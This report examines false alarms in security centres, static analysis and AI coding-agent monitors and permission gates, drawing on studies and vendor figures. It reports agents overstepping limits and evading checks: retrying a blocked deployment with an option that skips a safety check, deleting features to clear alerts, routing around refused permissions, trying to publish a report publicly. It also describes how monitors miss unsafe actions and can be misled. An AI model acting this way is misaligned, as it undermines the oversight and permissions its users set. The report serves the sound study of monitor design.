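The line between benign triggers and false alarms is also blurry. One analyst had a customer that sells a "drop table", apparently a table with a folding side. Each sale set off an SQL injection alarm, because `DROP TABLE` is also a database command that deletes a table. This could count as a benign trigger, since the words matched the tool's rule, or just as well as a false alarm, since nobody had injected anything.

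Studies of these centres may disagree because people define "false positive" differently. Alahmadi and colleagues report that *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) found that analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem. An analyst who doesn't count benign triggers as false positives could truthfully say this while spending most of the day on alarms that need no action.

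The distinction matters for agent monitors because the remedies differ. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a test database and the monitor flags the deletion as permanent. The flag is correct, but the user wanted the deletion. Better recognition of dangerous commands would not prevent this alarm. The monitor needs information about what the user authorised, or the user needs to add an exception. Exceptions are risky because a harmful action can look identical to the permitted one, as with the blanket rule for `python` commands at OpenAI.

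People who know the context can also resolve such an alarm more quickly. At one centre, analysts investigated a burst of unusual network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool. Nobody had told the analysts about the tool, even though the networking team sat next to them. A user who approves an agent's actions usually knows what they asked for. Someone who reviews a whole company's agent logs is more like those analysts, and may have to ask the user whether a deletion was intended.

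### What users say about permission prompts

Two surveys from 2026 asked developers how they handle requests from coding agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 users of such agents and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. For individual actions, the share ranged from 21% for reading files with passwords or other sensitive data to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

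Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were hardly more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully checked most or all of the code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew about the risks were no more careful either. Among those who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many incidents they heard of and how many actions they approved.

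Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. (People could choose more than one answer.) A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring because the requests were so similar. Others blamed deadlines or the number of requests.

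These explanations fit both rational discounting and habituation. Neither survey measured how many of the requests were harmless, so their results don't show how much false alarms contributed. Approving a familiar command without close review can also be sensible if the command could do little harm.

People's accounts of their own attention are not very reliable. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, although far fewer said they read the requests carefully. About 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Anthropic's testers were different people, but they approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, which is a reason to doubt the self-reports. Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. A person had explicitly approved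 most of the actions that went beyond the agent's authority.

People who judge alarms well may be unable to explain how they do it. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) describes a test in which 12 employees of a security operations centre judged real alarms from their own workplace. Their decisions were right in 83% of cases, but they could hardly ever justify them correctly. If people cannot explain a decision they have just made, their explanations for months of ignored warnings deserve even less confidence.

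Both surveys of agent users relied on volunteers, many recruited through social media or professional contacts, so people with strong opinions about agents may have been more likely to take part. *From Delegation to Action Approval* also paid its participants and discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished suspiciously fast.

### Other reasons to ignore a warning

Developers' accounts give at least as much evidence that warnings are ignored because they are unclear as because they are false. Of the 20 developers Johnson and colleagues interviewed, 19 had trouble understanding results, and analysts in the security centres complained about alarms that came with a one-sentence description and no visible reasoning. Christakis and Bird suggest that people who do not understand how an analyser works may call any confusing result a false positive. Some complaints about false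 positives may therefore be about bad explanations, and a more accurate tool would not necessarily end them.

People who review an agent's actions face the same difficulty when a command does not show what its effects will be. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in the code, were less likely to approve four kinds of action without close review, including destructive commands. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, though careful people may simply be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review actions closely. A monitor that blocks an action could help by naming the instruction that the action exceeded. Someone who reads the log later also needs the user's original request, because the entry makes little sense without it.

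The effort of fixing alerts seems to explain only part of why they stay in the code. In the five Coverity projects, the typical fix changed only two to seven lines of the affected file, but alerts stayed for a median of 36 to 245 days. Longer fixes tended to take more time, though the link was mostly weak. These line counts may understate the effort, because developers may have fixed only the easy problems and a four-line fix can take hours to work out. Still, alerts that developers had marked as bugs also needed only small changes. Developers fixed these alerts faster than the others in three of the projects, while Coverity's own severity rating made no clear difference to speed in four of the five. Developers may have found it harder to decide that an alert deserved attention than to fix it.

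With agents, the effort depends on when the person sees the action. Refusing a command takes one click, but the agent then has to find another way, which can create a new task for the user. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. He could not tell whether it was still staying within the limits he had set. If the person first sees the action in a log, they may have to restore deleted data or replace a leaked password, which is much harder than changing a few lines of code.

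Poor timing is a problem for both kinds of tool. Fifteen of the developers Johnson and colleagues interviewed said that tools fitted badly into their work, often because they had to leave their editor or wait for results. A permission prompt comes in time to prevent harm, but it often interrupts a user who gave the agent the task in order to do something else. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Logs don't interrupt the user, but they reach the reader late, as Facebook's nightly list of bugs did.

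Sometimes nobody is responsible for dealing with warnings. *How Developers Engage with Static Analysis Tools in Different Contexts* (2019) found that 66% of projects defined how developers should use particular analysers, but only 37% enforced their use for new contributions. Microsoft developers who had stopped using an analyser most often did so because their team's policy had changed.

Even staff assigned to respond to alarms may not act on them. Alahmadi and colleagues describe the 2013 theft of credit card data from the American retailer Target. A new detection tool flagged the attackers' software, and the company's security centre in Bangalore passed the alarm to staff in Minneapolis, who took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suspect that the staff distrusted the alarm, but give no direct evidence for this.

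A permission prompt goes to the user whose work is waiting, but often no one is responsible for reviewing a logged action. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58% of respondents wanted lasting records or audit logs, but 42% said they sometimes cut short or skipped reading an agent's reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information. Only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* said they logged or audited their agents' actions. For the rest, even an accurate alert in a log would go unread unless someone else had the job of reading it.

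## Experiments in which a model reads the alert

A team can use a language model to make sure every alert gets read. The model may sort warnings for a person, who then sees only the ones it keeps, so bad sorting hides real problems from that person. Or the model may have to respond to the alert, as a coding agent does when a gate blocks its action. A bad response can damage the model's own work.

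### Filters that looked nearly perfect

Researchers were training software to filter code warnings long before they had language models. *Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools* (Kang, Aw and Lo, 2022) examined a leading method, which used 23 properties of a FindBugs warning, its file and their history to predict whether developers would fix the warning. Earlier studies had reported precision of up to 98% and recall of up to 96%. Kang and colleagues reproduced the strong results on 31,058 warnings from nine projects, then found two mistakes in how earlier researchers had tested the method.

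Some of the 23 properties revealed the label the filter was supposed to predict. One was the balance of useful and useless warnings in the same file. The researchers had calculated it from the labels of every warning in the file, including the one the filter was judging, and those labels were based on a version of the code from two years later. Most of the test warnings had also appeared in the training data, because a warning that stays in the code for months shows up in the versions used for both training and testing. Removing the duplicates cut the test set from 15,695 warnings to 2,615.

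Correcting both mistakes lowered the average F1 score from 0.88 to 0.31. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect filter scores 1. Kang and colleagues then rebuilt the leaking properties from information that would have been available at the time, which raised the score to 0.38. Labeling every warning as worth fixing scored 0.43.

The labels were also doubtful. Earlier studies counted a warning as real if it had disappeared two years later while its file remained, but a warning can also disappear because someone rewrote the code for another reason. When Kang and colleagues read 1,357 warnings that had disappeared, they could confirm only 49% as real. The base rate also depended on how long the researchers waited. Waiting four years instead of two raised the average share of warnings counted as real from 40% to 54%.

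Newer results that look nearly perfect deserve the same suspicion. Agrawal and Ahi (2025), in *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius*, report that a specially trained language model cut an analyser's false alarms from 225 to 20 and found all 170 known flaws in 25 projects. But they trained the model on publicly known vulnerabilities and partly used public vulnerability reports to decide which flaws the test projects contained, so some of those flaws may have been in the training data.

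### Language models as filters at Tencent

Du and colleagues tested language models on Tencent's private code, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. The test used 433 alarms about three common kinds of bug, such as dividing by zero, and 24% of the alarms were real. At Tencent, a developer reviews each alarm, and a second reviewer checks the ones the developer calls false. Five employees said each review takes about ten minutes, so an alarm takes 10 to 20 minutes.

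With a simple prompt, the four models removed only 26% to 52% of the false alarms and also dismissed 16% to 38% of the real bugs. In the best method, static analysis worked out which conditions must hold for the program to reach the suspected bug, and a model judged whether they could all hold at once. This method removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms and kept 75% to 88% of the real bugs. Checking an alarm took 13 to 58 seconds on average and cost between a quarter of a cent and 12 cents.

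Du and colleagues describe the recall as high but acknowledge that it is below the 90% that companies expect, so they suggest using the model to replace only one of the two rounds of human review. They also say that the model's explanations cut the time a person needs to check a warning from about ten minutes to three. The alarms that every method misjudged were in functions that were 96 lines longer than average and had 21 more conditional statements. People probably also take longest to check these alarms, so the filter may reduce review time by a smaller proportion than it reduces the number of alarms.

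The results would look quite different with another share of real alarms. The version with the best recall kept 88% of real bugs and 6% of false alarms. Here is what those rates would do to 1,000 alarms if a person needs ten minutes for each:

| Share of alarms that are real | Real bugs kept | False alarms kept | Precision after filtering | Real bugs dismissed | Hours of review saved per dismissed bug |
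|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 211 | 46 | 82% | 29 | 4 |
| 10% | 88 | 54 | 62% | 12 | 12 |
| 1% | 9 | 59 | 13% | 1 | 129 |

The second row is probably closer to Tencent's daily experience than the first, since more than 90% of the alarms were false before the researchers discarded those with missing code. When real bugs are rarer, precision falls, but the filter saves far more work for each bug it loses. The calculation assumes that the filter's error rates stay the same, but they would probably be higher on the alarms the researchers discarded, because the model would not have the code it needs to judge them.

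Filters also differ greatly in how many real flaws they dismiss. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, combined three agent programs with three models and tested them on 50 alerts from real Java projects, 19 of which pointed to real flaws. GPT-5 in a program called OpenHands removed 93% of the false alarms but also dismissed two thirds of the real flaws. DeepSeek Chat in the same program kept every real flaw but removed only 39% of the false alarms. A company that compared these two filters only by false alarms removed would choose the one that dismissed most of the real flaws.

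In the paper's headline result, the best combination reduced the share of safe test cases with an alert from 98.3% to 6.3% on OWASP's benchmark. That figure doesn't measure how many real flaws the combination dismissed. A further test on C and C++ code is more reassuring, because the same combination removed 21 of 22 false alarms and dismissed one of 28 real flaws. The test used projects whose flaws developers had fixed only after the model's training data ended.

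Nobody normally checks the alerts that a filter dismisses, so the filter's designer also has to decide what happens when the model fails to give a usable answer. *QASecClaw* (2026) describes a filter that keeps the whole batch of alerts if the model times out or returns garbled output. People then have more alerts to review, but the failure does not hide a flaw.

### False alarms and false assurances

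An analyser can wrongly report that a safety check is missing or that one is present. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether language models are equally sceptical of both claims. They used 916 pairs of C or C++ functions, each with a vulnerable version and a repaired one, and asked models to judge whether a function was vulnerable. They ran 16,572 audits across eleven model configurations.

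The code stayed the same while the analyser's notes varied across six conditions: no notes, all the true notes, only true notes about the code that the repair affected, only true notes about other code, a false assurance, and a false alarm. A false assurance might say that line 12 checks whether a number is negative, when line 12 only returns an error code. The model could detect every false note by reading the function.

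For a model called deepseek-chat, the results were as follows:

| Function | Correct with true notes | Correct with false notes |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable, with a false assurance | 75% | 64% |
| Repaired, with a false alarm | 67% | 79% |

False assurances made the model miss real vulnerabilities, but false alarms made it more accurate. In its answers, the model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. Liu and Gao suggest that an alarm about a missing check leads the model to look for the check and find it, whereas an assurance gives it a reason to look elsewhere.

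Some models call almost everything vulnerable, so an alarm cannot push them much further. To allow for this, Liu and Gao measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes about the same code:

```
asymmetry = [P(says safe | false assurance) − P(says safe | true notes)]
          − [P(says vulnerable | false alarm) − P(says vulnerable | true notes)]
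```

Liu and Gao computed the first bracket on vulnerable functions and the second on repaired ones. A positive score means that assurances influence the model more than alarms do. They recorded their prediction of a positive score before testing seven more models, and the average was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). Six of the seven models had a positive score. False assurances significantly reduced vulnerability detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points, while false alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

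This does not mean that models are good at recognising false alarms. In another test, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check each claim separately. It rejected 79% of the false alarms, but it also rejected 45% of the true warnings about missing guarantees. Some of its success with false alarms therefore came from a tendency to reject alarms whether or not they were true, which would be harmful in a filter. It also rejected 76% of the false assurances, so it could recognise most of them but had not checked them during the audit.

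With false assurances present, deepseek-chat's detection rate rose from 54% to 66% when the model first checked the notes in a separate step and was then shown which claims the code contradicted. A second model gained half as much, which may have been chance. Instructions in the prompt were less dependable. Relabelling the assurances as claims to verify added 18 points on the first set of functions but only about 8 on a new set, and the smaller gain may also have been chance.

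### When the model has to act on the alert

Liu and Gao's models only had to give a verdict. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) studied models that received alerts while writing a program. In one of their methods, Steering, an analyser checks the code after every new line. If it raises an alert, the software deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and a recommendation to the prompt, and has the model continue from there. The prompt includes an instruction to follow the recommendation only if it does not conflict with the task.

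One set of tasks did conflict with an alert. The models had to write web servers that accept connections from outside the machine they run on, which requires the network address `0.0.0.0`. The analyser has a rule against that address because it can expose a server to strangers. In a typical program, following the alert changes one line:

```python
# what the task requires
app.run(host="0.0.0.0")

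# what the alert leads to
app.run(host="127.0.0.1")
```

The second version runs without an error, but nobody outside the machine can reach it. In 83 cases, the rule raised an alert and the same model had produced a working server without the analyser. The models removed the required address in 79 of them. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models, the share of working servers fell from 65.9% to 48.0%. Attacks also succeeded against fewer servers, largely because the attackers couldn't reach them either. An older method, which has the model repair finished programs until the analyser raises no alerts, left only 2.4% of DeepSeek's servers working.

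The same model disputed 75% of the false alarms in Liu and Gao's study. The two results are compatible because a model can be good at checking whether an alert is true but bad at deciding whether it matters. Liu and Gao's false alarms were incorrect claims about code, so the model could disprove them by reading the code. The alert about the address was accurate but inappropriate given the task, which security analysts would call a benign trigger.

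The experiment also made the alert hard to refuse. If the model wrote the flagged line again, the software deleted the whole program and made the model start over, up to five times. The model could finish without the analyser only after the fifth deletion. The result of 79 in 83 therefore measures how models respond to an alert that keeps coming back, and an alert that appeared only once might have had less effect.

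On another benchmark, RiskyPy, 39% to 52% of the flagged programs that worked were secure, so the alerts on them were false. The alerts carried almost no information about whether a program was secure. For DeepSeek, the analysers flagged 94% of the insecure programs and about 86% of the secure ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.1. These figures are approximate because a language model judged which programs were secure, and two human experts who labelled 50 of the programs agreed on only 33.

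Even so, the alerts helped DeepSeek on that benchmark. The share of its programs that both worked and were secure rose from 52.5% to 64.4%, although the share that worked at all fell from 96.3% to 82.2%. It gained nearly as much when it reviewed its own code without an analyser, but used far more computation. Two older models from the Qwen family did not improve significantly. They often broke the program when the fix involved restructuring the code, for example to remove a function that executes text as code.

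Lunghi and colleagues call the models' behaviour "overcompliance" and contrast it with alert fatigue. Developers who ignore a false alarm leave working code as it is, whereas a model that follows the alarm may break it. But people follow some false alarms, and models don't follow all of them. The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment went along with 35% of an aid's false alarms, and DeepSeek kept the flagged code in 53% of cases when the rule concerned web addresses that many tasks required it to use. The damage still differs in kind, because a false alarm harms a developer's work mainly by making the developer less likely to read the next alert, while a model can ruin its work in response to a single one.

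People's willingness to read alerts depends largely on precision, which falls as real problems become rarer. If a model instead follows each alert regardless of how many earlier ones were false, the damage depends on the number of false alerts rather than on precision, and that number hardly changes with the base rate. As unsafe actions become rarer, the monitor would then become less useful but do about as much damage.

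### Coding agents that receive review findings

The models in that study wrote single files and could not run their code or ask questions. Lunghi and colleagues warn that agents may react differently. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) tested the coding agent Claude Code with three recent Anthropic models on 25 proposed code changes with planted defects and five without. The agents made good use of accurate alerts. A commercial checker's findings raised the share of runs with a proper repair from 26% to 69% for the smallest model, Haiku 4.5, and from 45% to 93% for the largest, Fable 5.1. Wynter's company makes the checker, and she chose defects that it could detect, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

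The models did not always respond as the developer would have wanted. An agent can clear an alert about a new feature by deleting the feature. When Wynter switched off the part of the checker that reports such deletions, each of the three models removed a feature in 17 to 29 of its 125 runs. With that part on, each did so in seven runs or fewer. The alerts were correct, so a monitor with no false alarms would not necessarily prevent this kind of damage.

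The five changes without planted defects are closer to a test of false alarms. Wynter counted how often the agents edited the code anyway:

| What the agent received | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A request to review the change and fix any problems | 16 of 25 runs | 25 of 25 runs |
| Comments from GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot | 12 of 15 runs | 12 of 15 runs |
| A request to fix the checker's findings, of which there were none | 0 of 25 runs | 0 of 25 runs |

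The agents usually acted on Copilot's comments, but they edited the code about as often when nobody had commented on it. The comments may also have suggested real improvements. The table is therefore weak evidence that agents obey false alarms. It fits better with the idea that an agent asked to fix problems assumes there are some. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) raises a similar concern about users who keep asking an agent to improve already correct code, when the honest answer would eventually be that nothing needs changing.

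An incomplete list of alerts can also mislead an agent. In one of Wynter's tests, a change had broken four calls to the same function, but the checker reported only one. In four of five runs, Haiku repaired that call and stopped, although it had fixed the whole problem every time without the checker. Like Liu and Gao's false assurances, the missing alerts apparently gave it a reason to stop looking.

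### From flagged code to blocked actions

None of these experiments involved a gate that wrongly blocks an action, so they don't show what an agent does after such a block. An agent that receives a code alert can keep the flagged line if it has good reason to. In the 79 cases, models had some of this freedom but still gave up something the task required. A blocked agent cannot run the command, even if it is sure the block is a mistake.

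A blocked agent may find a harmless substitute, in which case the false alarm only causes a retry, or it may stop and ask the user. It may also leave out the blocked step and finish the rest. This is the closest parallel to the unreachable servers and perhaps the worst outcome, since the user may not notice until later. Or the agent may reach the same result by a route that the monitor does not detect. Something similar happened in the code experiments. On RiskyPy, four methods of passing alerts to the models increased the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons, but significantly increased the share of working and secure programs in only two.

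There is reason to expect agents to break fewer tasks. They can often run a program and discover that it no longer works, and current agents use stronger models than the ones that removed the address. The static analyser also could not detect that the task required an open address, whereas Anthropic's gate reads the user's messages before it decides. Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing alerts that conflict with the task before the model sees them, and a gate that interprets the user's request correctly already does part of this.

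But a code alert usually comes with a suggested fix, while a block may only rule out an action. If the task is to publish a package and the gate blocks publishing, rewriting the command will not help.

If even a small share of false blocks broke tasks, a gate would waste much more time. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, Anthropic's gate makes 4.8 false blocks for each true one. If each needs only a one-minute retry, they waste less than five minutes in total. Suppose, as an illustration, that one false block in 20 also breaks a task that takes two hours to repair. The average false block then wastes seven minutes, and the gate wastes 34 minutes for each unsafe action it stops. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, it wastes over five and a half hours, most of it spent repairing harmless tasks.

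## Records from agent monitors in daily use

Records from real use could show whether a false block usually leads to one retry or makes the task fail. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some figures on the approval gates in their coding agents, and Anthropic has also published figures on users who approve actions by hand. Most of these figures come from the companies that sell the gates.

### How Claude Code checks an action

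Suppose a user tells Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent decides to force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the shared server. Claude Code's gate, called auto mode, first looks for a rule, written by the user or their employer, that allows the command, forbids it or requires a prompt. Auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to permit any code, such as one for every `python` command, because they would keep the riskiest commands away from the monitor. Narrow allow rules still apply, but Anthropic warns that they can let through a destructive option their author did not foresee. It offers a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the monitor.

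If no rule applies, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project. Nearly everything else goes to the monitor, where the fast filter either flags the action or lets it through, and the second stage reasons about the flagged actions. No user request can override the monitor's hard rules, such as the one against sending sensitive data outside. Soft rules, such as the one against force pushes, don't block an action if a written exception covers it or the user asked for exactly that action. "Clean up the PR" is too vague to permit a force push, and according to Anthropic, even "you can force-push" is not enough, because it does not name the branch.

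By default, the monitor treats only the project folder and the servers already linked to it as trusted, so it flags a push to another of the company's repositories as a possible leak. Anthropic lists such pushes among the most common false positives. Security analysts would call them benign triggers. The remedy is to give the monitor a list of places the company trusts, which Claude Code offers to draft after several blocks. If the monitor returns no usable answer, Claude Code denies the action, so a technical failure delays the work but does not let a dangerous command through.

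### How Codex checks an action

OpenAI's Codex relies more on its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system usually confines the agent to the current workspace, and network access is off by default. The agent can edit files and run routine commands there, but must ask before going further, for example to fetch a web page. If Auto-review is on, the request goes to a separate reviewer agent instead of the user.

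OpenAI typically gives the reviewer the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant commands and their outputs, and the proposed action. The reviewer can also look up missing facts but rarely does. Anthropic's monitor receives much less. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and command outputs, the monitor did worse on a test set of real unsafe actions. A version that received only the commands missed the fewest unsafe actions, but it blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

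Command outputs can help a reviewer. If a user says "cancel my job", the outputs may show whether the job the agent is trying to delete belongs to that user. But they can contain instructions planted by an attacker. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's own testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Auto-review also does not run for actions the sandbox already allows, so it would not stop the agent from deleting the wrong file in the workspace.

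### What follows a denial

Under both gates, a blocked agent receives an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. Claude Code usually adds only the name of a rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", while Codex passes on the reviewer's explanation, which probably helps the agent find a safer alternative.

According to Trębacz and colleagues, Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of the denials it receives. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 reviews led to seven denials. Codex continued by a safer path after four of them and stopped to ask the user after the other three. These are the most direct figures on what an agent does after a block, but they combine correct and false denials. They also do not show whether "acceptable" solutions include tasks that Codex finished by leaving out the blocked step.

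Claude Code pauses auto mode and asks the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, then resumes auto mode once the user approves an action. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Codex's rolling window suits long sessions better because scattered false alarms drop out of the count, whereas Claude Code counts every block in the session toward its limit of 20, even if the blocks are hours apart.

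These limits also stop an agent that keeps trying to reach a forbidden result. Auto mode misses 17% of real unsafe actions. If each attempt independently had that chance of getting past the monitor, an agent would succeed within three attempts 43% of the time and within ten attempts 84% of the time. The monitor's errors are probably not independent, so the true increase is likely to be smaller. Anthropic originally ended an unattended run when it reached the limit. According to its current documentation, the action is still blocked but the agent keeps working. This keeps false alarms from ending overnight jobs, but it also removes the limit on attempts in unattended runs.

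In both products, users can reopen a denied action and let the agent try again. How often they do so would be a useful measure of false alarms, similar to the "Not useful" clicks that Google counts. OpenAI says it monitors these overrides, but neither company gives a figure in its account of its gate.

### The present defaults

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. It has since extended the default to all plans for sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Unattended runs start in manual mode unless someone chooses another mode, and Claude Code then denies any action that needs approval and does not have it.

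Codex still asks the user for approval. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese version of its permissions page, recommends this setting for most tasks and says that users must enable Auto-review in the settings before using it in the desktop app. OpenAI turns Auto-review on for its own staff and requires them to use the sandbox.

A typical Claude Code user therefore sees few alerts, while a typical Codex user remains the person who answers them.

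### Error rates and the samples behind them

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or fetching a web page.

| Sample | Size | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
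| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

An overeager agent understands the user's goal but does more than the user would approve. In one case from Anthropic's log, a safety check stopped a deployment, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

A miss rate of 17% is nine actions out of 52. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The filter's 6.6% does not match a whole number of the 52 actions, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

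The miss rate in daily use could also be higher for two reasons that the interval doesn't account for. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set excludes any that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the fast filter on the same set, which tends to make results look better than they would on new actions.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. It might treat "clean up the PR" as permission for a force push, or treat an earlier approval as covering a similar action. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the prompt, but found no change that did more good than harm. Training the monitor on more examples of dangerous commands would do little to reduce these misses, because the errors come from misjudging how far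 the user's permission extends.

OpenAI measured recall only on synthetic cases. Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of attacks that used planted instructions to run code, steal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI also counted planted instructions to delete or tamper with data, its recall on attacks fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional actions it missed were not serious enough to deny.

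These results do not show that Auto-review is better than auto mode. Anthropic's gate also did much better on synthetic cases than on real ones, although the two sets contained different kinds of action. Both companies' figures are for older models. Anthropic tested its monitor on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but now uses Sonnet 5 by default, and OpenAI's figures are for GPT-5.4.

### Who decided that an action was safe

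To measure a false-positive rate, someone has to decide which actions were safe. Anthropic does not explain how it did this for the 10,000 tool calls. If it assumed that all of them were harmless, it counted some correct blocks as errors. At a base rate of one unsafe action in 1,000, the sample would contain ten, and the gate would block about eight of them. About eight of the 40 apparent false alarms would then be correct blocks, and the false-positive rate would be about 0.3%.

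OpenAI compared Auto-review's decisions with those of users. Auto-review accepted 99.1% of the requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved, so it disagreed with users on about 90 in 10,000. But Trębacz and colleagues themselves say that tired users approve commands they do not fully understand. Suppose 50 of 10,000 approved requests were dangerous and the users had not noticed. If Auto-review caught 90% of dangerous requests, it would deny 45 of them, so half of its disagreements with users would be correct. The five it missed would be counted as successes because users had approved them too.

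If only ten of the 10,000 were dangerous, nine of the 90 denials would be correct, and treating "approved by a user" as "safe" would introduce little error. At low base rates, careless approvals therefore barely affect the false-positive rate, but they make user approvals a poor way to measure misses.

Experts could easily check the denials because there are so few. Finding the unsafe actions that auto mode allows is much harder. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, they would make up about one in 5,900 allowed actions, so an expert would have to read about 59,000 allowed actions to find ten. This helps explain why companies test recall on synthetic cases.

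The number of denials does not show how well a gate works either. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that roughly 10% of Claude Code sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial, and takes this as evidence that the gate has a real effect without holding up legitimate tasks. But false alarms alone could produce the same figure. If the false-positive rate is 0.4% and errors are independent, a session in which the gate checks 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block. One Gusto engineer said the gate was right to stop him, but someone would have to check a sample of denials to find out how often they are correct.

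Individual cases show that some blocks prevent serious harm. At Anthropic, auto mode stopped an agent that was about to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs programs. The agent had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. In another case, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead.

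### Signs of fatigue among users

Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and later put the figure at 97%. It suspects that many users approve by reflex. A high approval rate can't prove this, because most of the actions are safe.

Suppose a user sees 10,000 prompts, ten of which are for unsafe actions. A user who refused only those ten would approve 99.9% of the prompts, while one who approved 97% would refuse 300. A careful user might refuse the ten unsafe actions and 290 harmless but unwanted ones. A user who refused 300 prompts at random would have only about a one-in-four chance of refusing at least one unsafe action, but would have the same approval rate. OpenAI's reviewer approves even more requests than Claude Code's users do, and OpenAI presents its 99.1% approval rate as evidence that Auto-review is easy to work with.

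The increase in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is slightly more informative. Users who write allow rules stop seeing prompts for routine commands, so a larger share of the remaining prompts should be questionable and the approval rate should fall. It rose instead, which could mean that users had become less careful. But the agents may also have started to propose better commands, or Anthropic may have counted differently the second time.

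Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This shows that they do read some requests and object to them. However, rejecting a plan is often a routine part of the work. Users choose "No, keep planning" and then say what to change. A harmless plan can still need revision, whereas a single command usually needs only approval. The gap may therefore reflect how often users want something different more than how carefully they look for danger.

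The ways users avoid prompts are better evidence that they find prompts a nuisance. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow interpreters such as `python`, which is nearly the same. If these are percentages of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are percentages of rule-writers, about 24% of active users wrote a very broad rule.

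Prompts were off from the start in 25% of interactive sessions, and 62% of users had ever turned them off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% overstates the problem because it includes people who exempted a single harmless command, such as one that runs their tests. Some of the sessions without prompts may also have run in disposable environments where the agent could do little damage. OpenAI found more worrying exceptions among its own staff, including a settings file that always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which apparently starts a second agent without the usual restrictions.

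Writing a rule or switching prompts off is a deliberate decision. This fits rational discounting better than habituation, since people who no longer notice a prompt have little reason to remove it. Developers at Google similarly hid warnings in their personal settings. Users who remove prompts may be right that most are useless, but a broad rule also removes the few that matter.

Some users check an agent's actions themselves when a mistake would do the most harm, which is where the threshold formula recommends reading alerts. Vorwerck describes a cloud engineer at Gusto who normally uses auto mode but checks each action when the agent works on live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, switches back to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's code for him. These are selected success stories on the vendor's website, so they do not show how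 many people do the same.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions under manual approval and under auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 corresponds to deleting rows from a live database, and 10 to permanent damage across a company.

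Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested. Under auto mode, the share was 2.4%. Auto mode also had the lower share at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

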